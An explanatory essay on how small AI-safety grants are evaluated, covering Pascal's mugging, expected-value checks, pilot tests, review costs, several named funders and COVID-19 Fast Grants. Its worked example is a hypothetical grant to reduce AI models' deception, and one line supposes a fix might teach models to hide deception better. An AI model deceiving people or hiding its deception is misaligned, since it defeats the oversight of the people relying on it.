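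Balfour's dialogue is a new version of an older puzzle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced it in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a story in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, which makes the expected gain about 100 happy days, for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal can find no mistake in the calculation and hands over the wallet. However low a chance Pascal had given, the mugger could have promised enough days to outweigh it.

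Karnofsky answered that the uncertainty grows with the size of the promise. Suppose the values of ordinary actions average 0 with a spread of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X but could easily be wrong by X. Adjusting the claim toward the average gives an expected value of X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so the mugger's case gets weaker as the promise gets larger.

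In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord accepted the general principle but not this use of it. The formula assumes that the values of actions follow a normal distribution, the bell curve on which extreme values are practically impossible, and Ord thought this was the wrong curve for a mugging. His objection matters for hits-based giving, which assumes that extreme successes do happen. On the logarithmic scale used above, with a fixed error, a bigger claim still raises the adjusted value, but by much less than the claim suggests.

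Some philosophers accept the mugger's reasoning in principle. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that for any sure benefit and any probability, however tiny, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to save one person from malaria for certain or to fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson defends this conclusion despite finding it counterintuitive.

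*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to reject. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, then for one that gives 100 years and is another 0.1% less likely to work, and so on. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 swaps the ticket offers 10^50,000 years of life and has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. Anyone who prefers the first ticket to the last must either refuse some swap along the way, giving up a tenfold increase in the prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

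Someone might refuse a swap because value has a ceiling, beyond which more happy years add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas reply that if the ceiling applied to the good in the whole universe, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty could become nearly worthless just because things had gone very well in distant galaxies. Wilkinson adds that people's intuitions about small chances are poor evidence. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a 1 in 100 chance of being false as on one with a 1 in a million chance.

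Others would ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. This would stop the mugger, but the result depends on how someone divides up the outcomes. Ten more years of life could go in countless slightly different ways, each too unlikely to count, yet nobody should ignore an even chance of living ten more years. Similarly, a funder who ignores any chance below 1 in 10,000 must reject the $5,000 project with a chance of 1 in 20,000. But the same funder might accept 20,000 such projects considered together, which would cost $100 million and have a 63% chance of at least one success if they succeed or fail independently.

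A better argument for discounting, made in Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down*, is that evidence is usually too coarse to support a definite figure for a very unlikely outcome, so it is sometimes reasonable to treat the chance as zero. On this view, the mugger is wrong to demand an exact number when Pascal has no grounds for one.

The $5,000 grant is a long way from these extremes. Lewis (2023), in "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian", notes that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million, so 1 in 20,000 is not too small to act on. Lewis adds that most people who work on AI safety think the danger itself is far more likely than that. But a large danger doesn't guarantee that a particular $5,000 will do anything about it. The grant's 1 in 20,000 chance is also an estimate, unlike the known odds of a fair lottery, and could be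 100 times too high.

A fixed price also protects funders from Pascal's mugging, in which a huge claimed payoff is used to justify a bet with a tiny chance of success. If a funder has decided in advance that no outcome is worth more than $100 million, an applicant cannot rescue a weak proposal by adding more future lives to the calculation. A one in a quadrillion chance of a $100 million outcome is worth far less than a cent. The price is a rough judgement, and someone willing to bet on any tiny chance of a large enough payoff would call it arbitrary, but it applies equally to every proposal.

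### What a funder can still work out

An invented project shows what can be done with such poor information. A researcher asks for $5,000 of computing time to test whether a cheap change to an AI model's training data makes it less likely to deceive people. The funder can split the mechanism into four steps and estimate the chance of each one, assuming the earlier ones happen:

- The change works in a small model: 1 in 10.
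- It also works in the most capable models: 1 in 5.
- An AI company adopts it and would not have found it otherwise: 1 in 10.
- It then prevents harm worth $100 million: 1 in 20.

The overall chance of success is 1 in 10,000, twice the break-even probability. The expected value is $10,000, or two dollars of good per dollar spent, so a funder that requires three would reject the grant.

That answer is not precise. If each of the four guesses were too high by a factor of two, the result would be 16 times too high. The result could also be too low, since a project may do good by a route that nobody wrote down, and every extra step makes success look less likely. The list mainly helps by breaking one impossible question into several smaller ones, some of which a person with the right experience can answer. For example, an engineer at an AI company may have a good idea of how often the company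 adopts outside methods.

The funder can also work backwards from the return it requires. To meet a bar of three dollars per dollar, the project needs an overall chance of 3 in 20,000. The first three steps together have a chance of 1 in 500, so the last one needs at least 7.5% instead of 5%. The funder then has to judge whether a method that a company has already adopted has at least a 7.5% chance of preventing $100 million worth of harm. If nobody can estimate that chance, the funder has at least learned that the case for the grant depends on it, and that more computing time will not settle it.

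Funders can avoid some of the guesswork by comparing the project with others near the funding bar. If the funder approved a $5,000 experiment last week on another way to reduce deception, the two projects share the last two steps and the $100 million. Any mistake in those affects both equally, so it doesn't change which project looks better. The funder then has to judge which idea is more likely to work, and researchers can have sensible opinions about that. The method helps much less when the project is a musical and the alternative is an experiment.

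Karnofsky later described two ways of thinking that help explain why funders use several such checks. In passages quoted in the comments on *The best cause will disappoint you*, *sequence thinking* means following one chain of best guesses to its conclusion. *Cluster thinking* means looking at a decision from several angles and limiting the influence of any very uncertain angle, however extreme its conclusion. For a small grant, the angles might be the chain of steps, the applicant's past work and how similar projects turned out. Karnofsky thought sequence thinking was better for generating ideas and cluster thinking was better for choosing between them, partly because successful forecasters combine several models.

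Another commenter replied that those forecasters combine predictions, which is different from combining recommendations. If three assessments put a project at 1, 1 and 10,000 times the funding bar, the average is 3,334 times the bar, almost entirely because of the third. If each assessment gets one vote, the extreme one is outvoted two to one, or at best leads the funder to look more closely. Voting protects a funder from wild claims, but it would also have led funders to reject many real hits.

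The expected value should also include possible harm. If the training change also had a 1 in 20,000 chance of doing $100 million worth of damage, perhaps by teaching models to hide deception better, its expected value would fall from $10,000 to $5,000. Unknown harms and unknown benefits don't necessarily cancel out, though funders may be tempted to assume they do. Balfour has Pascal make this assumption when the stranger points out that even Pascal's choice of shop could affect the survival of humanity. The stranger answers that being able to imagine both good and bad outcomes doesn't make them equally likely. Funders therefore need to look for specific ways in which a grant could do damage.

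### Paying for a test first

A funder can often pay for a small test before deciding on the full grant, as venture capitalists do. The earlier example of their method assumed that a project that failed the test could never have succeeded, but real pilots produce both false positives and false negatives.

Suppose one idea in 100 of a certain kind works. Developing an idea fully costs $200,000 and does $10 million worth of good if it works, and nothing otherwise. Funding 1,000 of these ideas outright would cost $200 million and produce ten successes worth $100 million in total. That is only 50 cents of good per dollar, so nobody should fund them this way.

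Suppose a $5,000 pilot gives a promising result for 80% of the ideas that work and for 5% of those that don't. Piloting all 1,000 ideas costs the funder $5 million. Eight of the ten ideas that work look promising, and so do about 50 of the 990 that don't. Developing those 58 costs another $11.6 million, which brings the total to $16.6 million. The eight successes are worth $80 million, so the program does about $4.80 of good per dollar. That is well above a bar of three, although still only 1% of the original ideas work.

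The pilots in this example are worth funding only for their *value of information*, which is how much later decisions improve because of what a grant or a review reveals. Before the pilot, an idea has a 1% chance of working. A promising result raises that to about 14%, and developing the idea then returns about $7 per dollar. A disappointing result lowers it to about 0.2%, and the funder stops.

The pilot's weakness is false alarms, in which an idea that doesn't work looks promising. If this happened with 10% of such ideas instead of 5%, the program would only just meet the bar of three. At 30%, a promising result would raise the chance of success to just 2.6%, too low to justify $200,000, and the $5,000 spent on the pilot would be wasted. So before paying for a pilot like the experiment on deception, the funder should ask how often a worthless idea would produce an encouraging result. The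 pilot would be worth up to about $15,000 at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but nothing at a rate of 50%.

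## How do small-grant programs choose, and how much checking is worth its cost?

Estimating odds like these takes a reviewer's time, and on a grant of $5,000 or less, that time can cost more than the mistake it prevents. Small-grant programs differ mainly in who can approve a grant and how much that person has to find out first.

### The LTFF: scores and a threshold

The LTFF worked most like a traditional committee. Two of its managers, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, explained the process in 2023. Each application went to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. If the average was above a threshold, the fund made the grant. The managers were mostly trying to judge whether a project would clear the threshold, so they scored obviously good and bad projects only roughly.

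Averaging managers' scores can work against a funder who wants hits. A project that one manager scores at +5 and two others at +1 averages 2.3, which ranks it below a project that all three score at +3. The LTFF partly corrected for this. According to *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), the fund leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because its managers thought strong individual excitement was a better sign of a possible hit than mild agreement. Alignment Ecosystem Development, which runs websites for people new to AI safety, got $99,330 after a disagreement of this kind. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant, two other managers who examined it in detail were unconvinced, and the fund decided by a vote.

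Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *April 2023* that the LTFF paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million from January 2022 to April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each. It accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50% of those that passed an initial screen, so managers must have rejected about a quarter of applications without a full evaluation. The median response time was 29 days.

The acceptance rate is a poor measure of how carefully the managers checked. According to Bergal, Habryka and colleagues in *Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund accepted 54% of the applications that passed a first look in the second half of 2021, but only 24% in the 11 months from May 2023. In between, applications rose from 35 a month to 90, and FTX's collapse left less money for such projects. The fund raised its threshold for making a grant from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022, and to 2.9 by August 2023.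 Bergal and colleagues estimated that the threshold adopted in late 2022 would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year, so for many applicants the result depended on when they applied.

### What a borderline project looks like

To show donors what extra money would buy, Zhang and Parikh ranked six months of real applications by score and worked out how far down the list different budgets would reach. They then blended real applications into fictional ones. The fund would probably reject each project in this table with the budget in the row above.

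| Budget for six months | Score needed | Fictional project |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $7,500 for a physics doctoral student to spend four months moving into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $2,500 for two weeks' work on antitrust law and coordination on AI safety |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $11,000 for extra human evaluations in a study of ways to fine-tune language models |
| $10 million | Lower than the fund ever used | $2,000 for a doctoral student to present a paper that the managers don't think is very important |

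The cheapest project comes last. The managers weighed each project's value against its cost, so a low price alone could not justify funding a weak project.

Zhang also described a common type of borderline applicant, a recent graduate of a leading university who wants 6 to 12 months' pay for a project that excites a mentor but not the fund's managers. The applicant shows some interest and ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought a typical application like this would have narrowly passed a funding threshold of 2.0 and narrowly missed one of 2.5.

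A later list from the Long-Term Future Fund gave disguised descriptions of projects it had narrowly accepted or rejected, costing from $6,000 to $175,000. The cheapest would pay someone with a full-time industry job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. Another would give an expert in international law $25,000 to finish a book on governing AI. A commenter complained that the list did not reveal which projects had passed. That omission would hardly matter if the fund's scores were accurate, since projects near the bar would be about equally good. But the applicants all have impressive records, and a manager with a few hours to spare can easily fail to tell a very good project from a useless one.

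### Manifund: one person decides and explains why

Manifund's regrantors each decide alone which projects to fund. The first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025 each had a budget of at least $100,000. They included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Regrantors often find projects through work or friends, and they publish their reasons for funding a project beside its description. Manifund handles the payment, which can reach the recipient's account in under a week.

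Manifund does most of its checking earlier, when it chooses the regrantors. It looks for people who judge projects and people well, and ideally have five or more hours a month to find grants and write them up. It mostly avoids people who can already direct a philanthropist's money. It also steers regrantors away from organisations that have raised more than $1 million, because large funders probably know about them. Manifund expects people who decide alone to make more speculative grants than a committee would.

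Publishing the reasons for a grant lets donors judge a regrantor's record and can help the recipient raise money elsewhere. Manifund thinks that early public comments from two regrantors helped Timaeus, a research group, win funding from SFF.

But writing reports takes time, and the LTFF stopped requiring them because its managers were overwhelmed with applications. Asya Bergal, who was stepping down as the fund's chair, described the change in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). Bergal had hoped that managers would keep writing up grants voluntarily, but later thought it obvious that they wouldn't without encouragement. The fund also stopped requiring that every grant be public, which Bergal believed brought in better applicants. Zhang and colleagues later reported that Zhang had become somewhat less willing to grant anonymity, because Zhang suspected that some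 recipients asked for it only because a public funding source can be annoying.

### SFF: decide quickly, then let others mark the decision

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) combines a quick individual decision with a slower collective one. In early 2025, about 40 people, called Speculators, had roughly $20 million between them for speculation grants, up from $4 million when the program started, according to the fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025). A Speculator can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request, but the applicant still has to complete the full application because the main round will assess the same project later. The applicant keeps the speculation grant even if that round recommends less, and receives the difference if it recommends more.

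The main round also helps determine how much the Speculator can give away next. In SFF's example, Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the fictional Beta Institute, which leaves $150,000. The main round's evaluators then compare the value of that grant with the most valuable dollar granted in the round, without counting Alice's own opinion. Suppose they decide the grant was worth 33,000 of those dollars. Tallinn separately decides how much to put back into the Speculators' budgets. If he chooses three dollars for each dollar of assessed value, Alice's budget grows by $99,000 to $249,000, all of it for grants and none for Alice herself.

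If the evaluators had valued the grant at only $10,000, Alice would have got $30,000 back and had $180,000 left. At this rate, her budget shrinks whenever they value a $50,000 grant at less than about $16,700.

Speculators get this feedback within months, but a research project can take years to show results, so the panel can only judge how promising the project looks. A Speculator who wants a larger budget therefore has an incentive to choose projects that the next panel will like, which may exclude the best long shots. SFF allows grants that the panel is unlikely to value, but a Speculator who makes many of them will have less to give away later.

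A speculation grant is also the usual way into the main round. More than 95% of the applications that Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluators considered in past rounds had received one, so an applicant whom no Speculator supports will rarely reach the panel. The figure does not measure how many requests the Speculators turned down.

### BlueDot: a 15-minute form

BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants began with much smaller sums. After the first 77 grants, BlueDot Impact said it looked for concrete work already under way, a specific cost holding it up, and a reason to believe the work mattered. It aimed to decide in about five working days and might add a short call for requests over $5,000.

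These questions are quick to answer and cover a lot. Someone who has already started a project is more likely to finish it. If only a bill for computing time is holding up an experiment, the grant probably has some counterfactual impact. The third question, about the mechanism, is the hardest to answer well in a few minutes. BlueDot also had an advantage over most funders because it had taught or worked with many of the applicants.

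By late November 2026, the program had grown to 1,362 grants worth $4.3 million, about $3,200 each, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* page. The maximum grant is $20,000. The form still takes about 15 minutes, and decisions still take five days on average. But applicants no longer need to have work under way and can ask for money to explore a new direction. BlueDot now looks for a worthwhile direction, evidence that the applicant can make progress and a clear role for the money. Recipients must send a short report within 60 days of finishing.

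BlueDot also makes larger grants to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time. Its *Career Transition Grants* page lists 84, worth $5.3 million in total. The average grant is 20 times as large as the average Rapid Grant, but the form takes only three times as long to fill in. Decisions take about two weeks.

### What is a review worth?

Suppose a program receives many applications for $5,000 each. Thirty per cent of the projects are worth $20,000 each and the rest are worth nothing. If the program funds them all, it gains an average of 0.3 × $20,000 − $5,000 = $1,000 per application. With a perfect review, it would fund only the good projects and gain 0.3 × $15,000 = $4,500 per application. So a review is worth at most $3,500 per application, the average saved by not funding the worthless 70%.

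If the grants and the projects' values were a tenth as large, a perfect review would be worth $350. At $100 an hour, that pays for three and a half hours of the reviewer's time, including reading the form, calling the applicant and asking other researchers about the idea.

Real reviewers approve some bad proposals and reject some good ones, so their reviews are worth less than perfect ones would be. This table shows the most a funder should pay for reviews of different quality.

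| Reviewer | Good projects approved | Worthless projects approved | Value per $5,000 application | Value per $500 application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $3,500 | $350 |
| Good | 80% | 30% | $1,550 | $155 |
| Weak | 60% | 40% | $300 | $30 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | −$500 | −$50 |

A weak reviewer should spend no more than three hours on a $5,000 application and 18 minutes on a $500 one. Deciding by coin toss has a negative value because these projects are worth funding on average, so rejecting half of them at random loses half of the gain.

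The value of a review also depends on what else the money could do. A funder that requires three dollars of good per dollar spent would reject all these applications without a review, since they return only $1.20 per dollar on average. A perfect review would find the 30% that return four dollars. Each of those grants would do $5,000 more good than the funder requires, an average of $1,500 per application reviewed. The funder could do that much good elsewhere with $500, so even a perfect review is worth no more than $500 per application.

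The calculation changes more when hits are rare. Suppose one $5,000 project in 100 is worth $1 million and the other 99 are worth nothing. Funding them all gains an average of $5,000 per application. The good reviewer in the table raises that to about $6,500. The weak reviewer lowers it to about $4,000, even if the review is free, because missing 40% of the hits loses more money than rejecting most of the failures saves. A reviewer who approves 30% of the worthless projects has to recognise about 65% of the hits to do as well as funding everyone. The venture capitalists might not reach 65%, since they scored their biggest winners no differently from their failures.

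This is the best argument for light checking of speculative bets, but it only works if the funder can afford to fund everyone. Astral Codex Ten's grant program could not, and Scott Alexander funded only about 6% of applications in 2025. When a funder has to reject some applications anyway, even a weak review is better than drawing lots. Volunteer experts assessed only the shortlisted projects, and Alexander turned down some good ideas because nobody could examine them deeply enough for him to feel comfortable. About 100 other people had offered to help, but none of the grants clearly matched their expertise.

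In mid-2023 the LTFF had nine managers, most of whom worked 3 to 10 hours a week according to Bergal, and it was receiving about 90 applications a month. That allows roughly one to four hours per application, which is about right for a $5,000 request but seems very little for a $37,000 one. However, a larger grant justifies more hours only if they improve the decision, and no AI safety funder appears to have measured whether they do.

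In practice, managers decide by instinct how much to check. Oliver Habryka was unsure how a fund focused on the long-term future should relate to local meetups for Alexander's readers, since many of the meetups don't have that focus. Bergal and colleagues recorded that Habryka made the grant without settling the question because the request, for $22,000, was fairly small. Bergal approved $23,544 for an AI safety podcast without looking closely at the listener survey in the application, because hearing several episodes had already been fairly convincing.

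Applications take up applicants' time as well as reviewers'. If a thousand applicants each spend two hours on a form, they spend 2,000 hours in total, more than a year of full-time work, and most of them get nothing for it. With BlueDot's 15-minute form, they would spend 250 hours. These calculations leave out the serious damage some projects could do, so a quick check for harm can be worthwhile even on a very small grant.

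### What does waiting cost?

The LTFF probably spent a few hours on a typical application, but the median applicant waited 29 days, so most of that time must have been queueing. A program can become much faster without checking less if someone is free to read each application when it arrives.

Bergal blamed the delays on part-time managers who had other jobs and no formal supervision. The fund had replaced its three annual rounds with rolling applications, which Bergal thought had greatly increased its impact by bringing in projects that other funders never saw. But managers could no longer plan for one busy period and had to track many deadlines. The average wait across the fund's history was 54 days, far above the median because a few applicants had waited very long. The fund eventually used its application form to warn people with urgent requests that it might miss their deadline and to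 encourage them to apply elsewhere too.

Suppose a good project in the first example, worth $20,000, loses 5% of its value for each month that it starts late. A month's delay then costs $1,000 per good project funded. This cuts the value of the good reviewer's work from $1,550 to $1,310, so a careful review is still well worth a month's wait. It cuts the value of the weak reviewer's work from $300 to $120, enough to pay for little more than an hour's work.

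Some projects lose all their value if funding comes late. A plane ticket is useless after the conference, and a researcher who takes another job may never return to the idea. In October 2023, according to Manifund, the regrantor Joel Becker paid the philosopher Rob Long $7,200 so that he could spend five weeks studying whether AI systems might be conscious instead of applying for jobs. A funder who took two months to decide would have been too late. COVID-19 Fast Grants, a program for urgent pandemic research, faced an extreme version of this problem.

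Delays also grow when funders wait for one another. If a project needs $40,000 and two funders would each pay half, neither may want to commit first. A quick $10,000 grant lets the work begin and gives other funders something to examine, but it can also make them less willing to pay, since the project now needs less. SFF avoids some of this problem by treating a speculation grant as an advance on whatever the main round recommends, so an applicant usually gains nothing by waiting for the main round.

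A quick decision matters least when the project would go ahead unchanged a month later. In that case, the funder should use the time to ask another expert, if there is one.

### Part-time regrantors or full-time specialists?

Manifund argues for part-time grantmakers partly because it thinks many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. A professional with millions to spend has usually funded the obvious choices already, while a researcher may know of two or three excellent projects that no foundation has heard about. Giving another researcher a budget is also easier than hiring and training another member of staff, and the researcher can stay in a job where they come across new projects.

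Regranting also suits some people better than managing a fund. Bergal noted that Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, had left the LTFF but was a regrantor at Manifund. Regrantors choose when to make a grant and can ignore everything else, while LTFF managers had to handle every application that arrived, and the fund asked them for at least five hours a week. Bergal considered turning the LTFF into a group of regrantors but expected it would miss good applicants who came in through the open form.

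Rebecca Kagan, another former LTFF manager, replied to Bergal by arguing for full-time staff. Managers with little time relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. New organisations and unfamiliar ideas took longest to assess, which pushed the fund towards grants to individuals. Kagan wanted funders to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise.

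Bergal doubted that this would work. Weaker evaluators sometimes rejected an excellent project or missed a serious flaw. Bergal, the chair, could not tell from their summaries when this had happened, and so ended up reading the whole application anyway. Parikh added that experienced managers thought some grants were harmful that others considered borderline. As a compromise, Becker suggested training junior staff mainly to recognise possible harm, so that they could approve low-risk grants alone and pass only the riskier ones to a senior colleague. That seems sensible for microgrants, because wasting $3,000 matters little compared with the damage a harmful project might do.

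Kagan's criticism applies even more strongly to regrantors, who are supposed to use their own networks. Manifund tries to cover different places, subjects and types of organisation. But when it published a list of more than 30 people it wanted as regrantors in 2026, the category for people with unusual networks contained only one name, a college student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety research centre. Manifund acknowledged that it needed more. Applicants in countries where regrantors have no contacts still need an open application form and someone paid to read it.

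Neither part-time regrantors nor full-time funders have good evidence about returns. Manifund can point to early grants that went well, but it chose the examples, and full-time funders have successes too. A part-time regrantor probably has the advantage on a $5,000 grant to someone they already know, because the part of the review that takes the most work is already done. Full-time staff are more useful for evaluating strangers and new organisations with large budgets.

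Large funders and small-grant programs don't have to compete. Longview Philanthropy rarely considers grants below $200,000, so Manifund gave Longview grantmaker Aidan O'Gara a separate budget for smaller ones. For 2026, Manifund planned to invite more professionals who come across projects that are too small or too strange for their employers.

### How programs are preparing for more money

Expected donations from AI company staff have made a shortage of reviewers' time a bigger worry than a shortage of money. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the site's April 2026 announcement, predicted that billions of dollars would reach AI safety and that there would be too few grantmakers to handle the money.

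Manifund plans to add regrantors. With $2 million it could run a program like 2025's, with 10 to 15 regrantors starting with $100,000 each. With $5 million it might give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and another 20 people $50,000 each. It also wants employees of AI companies, who now have money as well as expertise, to pay for part of their own budgets while Manifund does the paperwork, an arrangement piloted with Leo Gao's microgrants.

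Lightcone Commons is meant to let several funders use each evaluator's work. Its main round uses SFF's method but is meant to take less of applicants' and evaluators' time and to run four times a year, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join, and *Introducing Lightcone Commons* explains that donors can choose whose evaluations to follow. The platform pays evaluators 2% of the sums they recommend and charges a 3% fee, according to *Lightcone Commons*. That 2% is $100 on a $5,000 grant, or one hour at the rate used above, and $10,000 on a $500,000 grant. If evaluators choose applications by how much they pay, they will spend their time on large applications rather than cheap bets.

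Grantmaking.ai is trying to get the public to do some of the reviewing. In its first round, anyone can read and comment on most applications. The organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away as regrantors, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*. Someone with good judgement can therefore earn a grant budget without knowing anyone at Manifund. But the organisers have to choose the best commenters long before anyone knows which projects worked, so commenters, like SFF's Speculators, are rewarded for sounding right to other people.

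### Could AI do the checking?

Large funders outside AI safety have started to test whether AI can help review proposals. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, makes half as many grants as it did seven years ago, while applications have risen by more than 80%. It is releasing data on up to 2,000 proposals so that researchers can test whether AI could lighten reviewers' work, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Stanford Impact Labs, a university program, is comparing AI rankings of proposals with its own past and current decisions, as described in *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*.

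The innovation program MIT Solve and several business schools tested a screening system built on GPT-4, a model that is now far out of date. *The Future of Grant Making*, by Wagh and Hanna, reports that the system was most reliable on objective criteria. That would help a small program weed out ineligible applications, but it would not help much with proposals that require subjective judgment, such as one for a musical.

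Manifund asked Anthropic's Claude to rank all its past regrants in hindsight, and included Claude's top five choices and its eighth in a published list of successes. Ranking past grants is much easier than judging new applications, because a successful project has usually attracted staff, publicity or more money by the time of the ranking.

An AI review costing a few cents would remove the expense that makes checking a $500 application hard to justify, and would be worth running even if its value were only $30. But the problem of rare hits would remain. An AI system that agreed perfectly with a funder's past decisions would repeat the funder's mistakes. If those decisions had missed 40% of the hits, the system would miss them too.

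## What have small and fast grants achieved in science?

AI safety funders have not measured whether more checking improves their decisions, but science funders have a longer record with small, quick and lightly reviewed grants. The best-known case is Fast Grants, which began funding COVID-19 research in April 2020. It started with a five-minute phone call between Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen, according to Stiffman (2023), in *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist*. The bioengineer Patrick Hsu founded the program with them.

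### Fast Grants: a decision in 48 hours

Collison and Cowen had learned that leading virologists were waiting to hear whether they could use their existing grants to study the new virus. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States, typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application. The founders wanted a form that scientists could complete in less than 30 minutes, a decision within 48 hours and payment a few days later. By their own account in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (a16z, 2021), they launched about ten days after having the idea.

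Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* offered $10,000 to $500,000 to applicants who ran a lab or research program at an academic institution, were already working on a project that could help within six months, and needed more money to finish it. It said that reviewers would prefer cheap projects with quick results. Recipients could spend the money on any COVID-19 research. In return, they had to send a monthly update, which could be a single paragraph, and post their papers online for anyone to read.

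Fast Grants' founders expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 in the first week. *Fast Grants update* (2020), on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, reported more than 100 grants worth $18 million a little over two weeks after the program was conceived. In total, the program received more than 6,000 applications and funded about 260 of them, or 4%. It gave away more than $50 million, an average of about $190,000 per grant.

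These grants were fast, but few were small by the standards of AI safety, and most were not long shots. The founders wrote that they had picked "the most obvious bets" and that only some of the grants were speculative, such as work on a vaccine against all coronaviruses. So the program is good evidence about funding work quickly, but much weaker evidence about funding projects that will probably fail.

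Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, read the applications. Each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours, an average of four to eight minutes of reviewer time per application. At least three reviewers read each application that won money, so many of the others can have had only a brief look. Strong support from one or two reviewers could be enough for a grant, as at the Long-Term Future Fund.

If a $5,000 request justifies an hour or two of review, a $190,000 request would normally justify far more than eight minutes. The case for so little checking rested on the pandemic. When thousands of people are dying each day, a month of review can do more harm than a few bad grants.

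The founders slowed down once the emergency changed. They allowed 14 days for the second call, in July 2020, because most of the obvious projects were under way and a closer look at the science had become more useful. Even the first call sometimes missed its target, though it was still very quick for a research grant. Jonathon Maguire, a Toronto paediatrician studying COVID-19 in families, waited ten days for approval and four more for the money (Borthwick, 2022, *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*).

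In late 2021 new donors gave the program nearly $7 million. It quickly sent almost $4 million of that to two universities for work on vaccines against all coronaviruses, according to George Mason University's *Fast Grants to aid in the development of a pan-coronavirus vaccine* (2021). The money had run out by January 2022.

### What can recipients tell a funder?

The founders asked recipients how much the grants had sped up their work. Of those who answered, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. If these answers are right, the program had an unusually large counterfactual impact.

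Recipients can judge some of this well because they know which other funders they had approached, how much money they had and what they would have cut. Their answers fit other reports from the time. The press office of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in May 2020 that the NIH had not yet funded any of the university's many COVID-19 proposals. John Bell, a cancer researcher in Ottawa who used a Fast Grant to develop a vaccine, told Borthwick that his cancer funding could not have paid for it.

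But recipients may exaggerate because they are grateful, want another grant, or dislike telling a donor that the money made no difference. The founders did not publish the number of people who answered, so readers cannot tell whether the least enthusiastic recipients stayed silent. The question is also ambiguous, because someone who would have run a smaller or later version of a study without the grant can reasonably say that "the work" would not have happened.

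The founders claimed much less for the program than a reader might infer from the 64% figure. They thought it quite possible that most recipients would eventually have found the money elsewhere, and their best guess was that the program had sped up some important work by perhaps six months.

Following up with the unsuccessful applicants could have helped show whether recipients needed the grants to finish their projects. More than 5,700 applicants were unsuccessful, and the rules required them all to have a project under way. If most of them finished without a grant, many of the recipients probably would have too. This comparison would be better evidence than the recipients' opinions alone. It would still be imperfect, because the reviewers chose the projects they thought best, and those might have found other money more easily.

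A survey like this also can't show whether the work was worth doing. When the founders wrote their account, about 356 papers had credited Fast Grants, several of them in leading journals. The founders acknowledged that many of the grants had led to no useful discovery and that the program had not made vaccines arrive any sooner. Finding out what a grant achieved requires following the project for years, and two of the program's best-known projects now have a long enough record.

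### A saliva test and an antidepressant

In early 2020 a standard COVID-19 test needed a special swab, a trained person to push it deep into the patient's nose, and chemicals to extract the virus's genetic material, all of which were scarce. A team at Yale University developed SalivaDirect, which uses saliva that people can collect themselves and replaces the extraction step with an enzyme and heat. In the team's comparison with swabs, the two methods agreed on 94% of positive cases. *Scalable solutions for global health* (Wyllie, Choate and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of materials at $1.21 to $4.39 per test.

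The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the test for emergency use in August 2020, and Yale let laboratories use the method free of charge. Wyllie and colleagues, who developed the test, report that by May 2024 more than 200 laboratories had joined the network and recorded over 6.5 million tests. Uddin, Hossain and colleagues (2023), in *SalivaDirect*, reported good results from a clinical setting in Bangladesh.

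The saliva test looks like a success, but it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to Fast Grants. *Lab Network Could Help Expand Access To Saliva-Based Testing* (Borfitz, 2022) reports that the first large supporter was the National Basketball Association, which gave $500,000 in May 2020. The Rockefeller Foundation and several companies helped later. Anne Wyllie, who led the project, told Borfitz that the team could get almost no money elsewhere at the start, so each early gift may have been essential. If two gifts were both essential, each donor can truthfully claim that the test would not exist without its gift, and a reader who adds up the donors' claims will count the same success twice.

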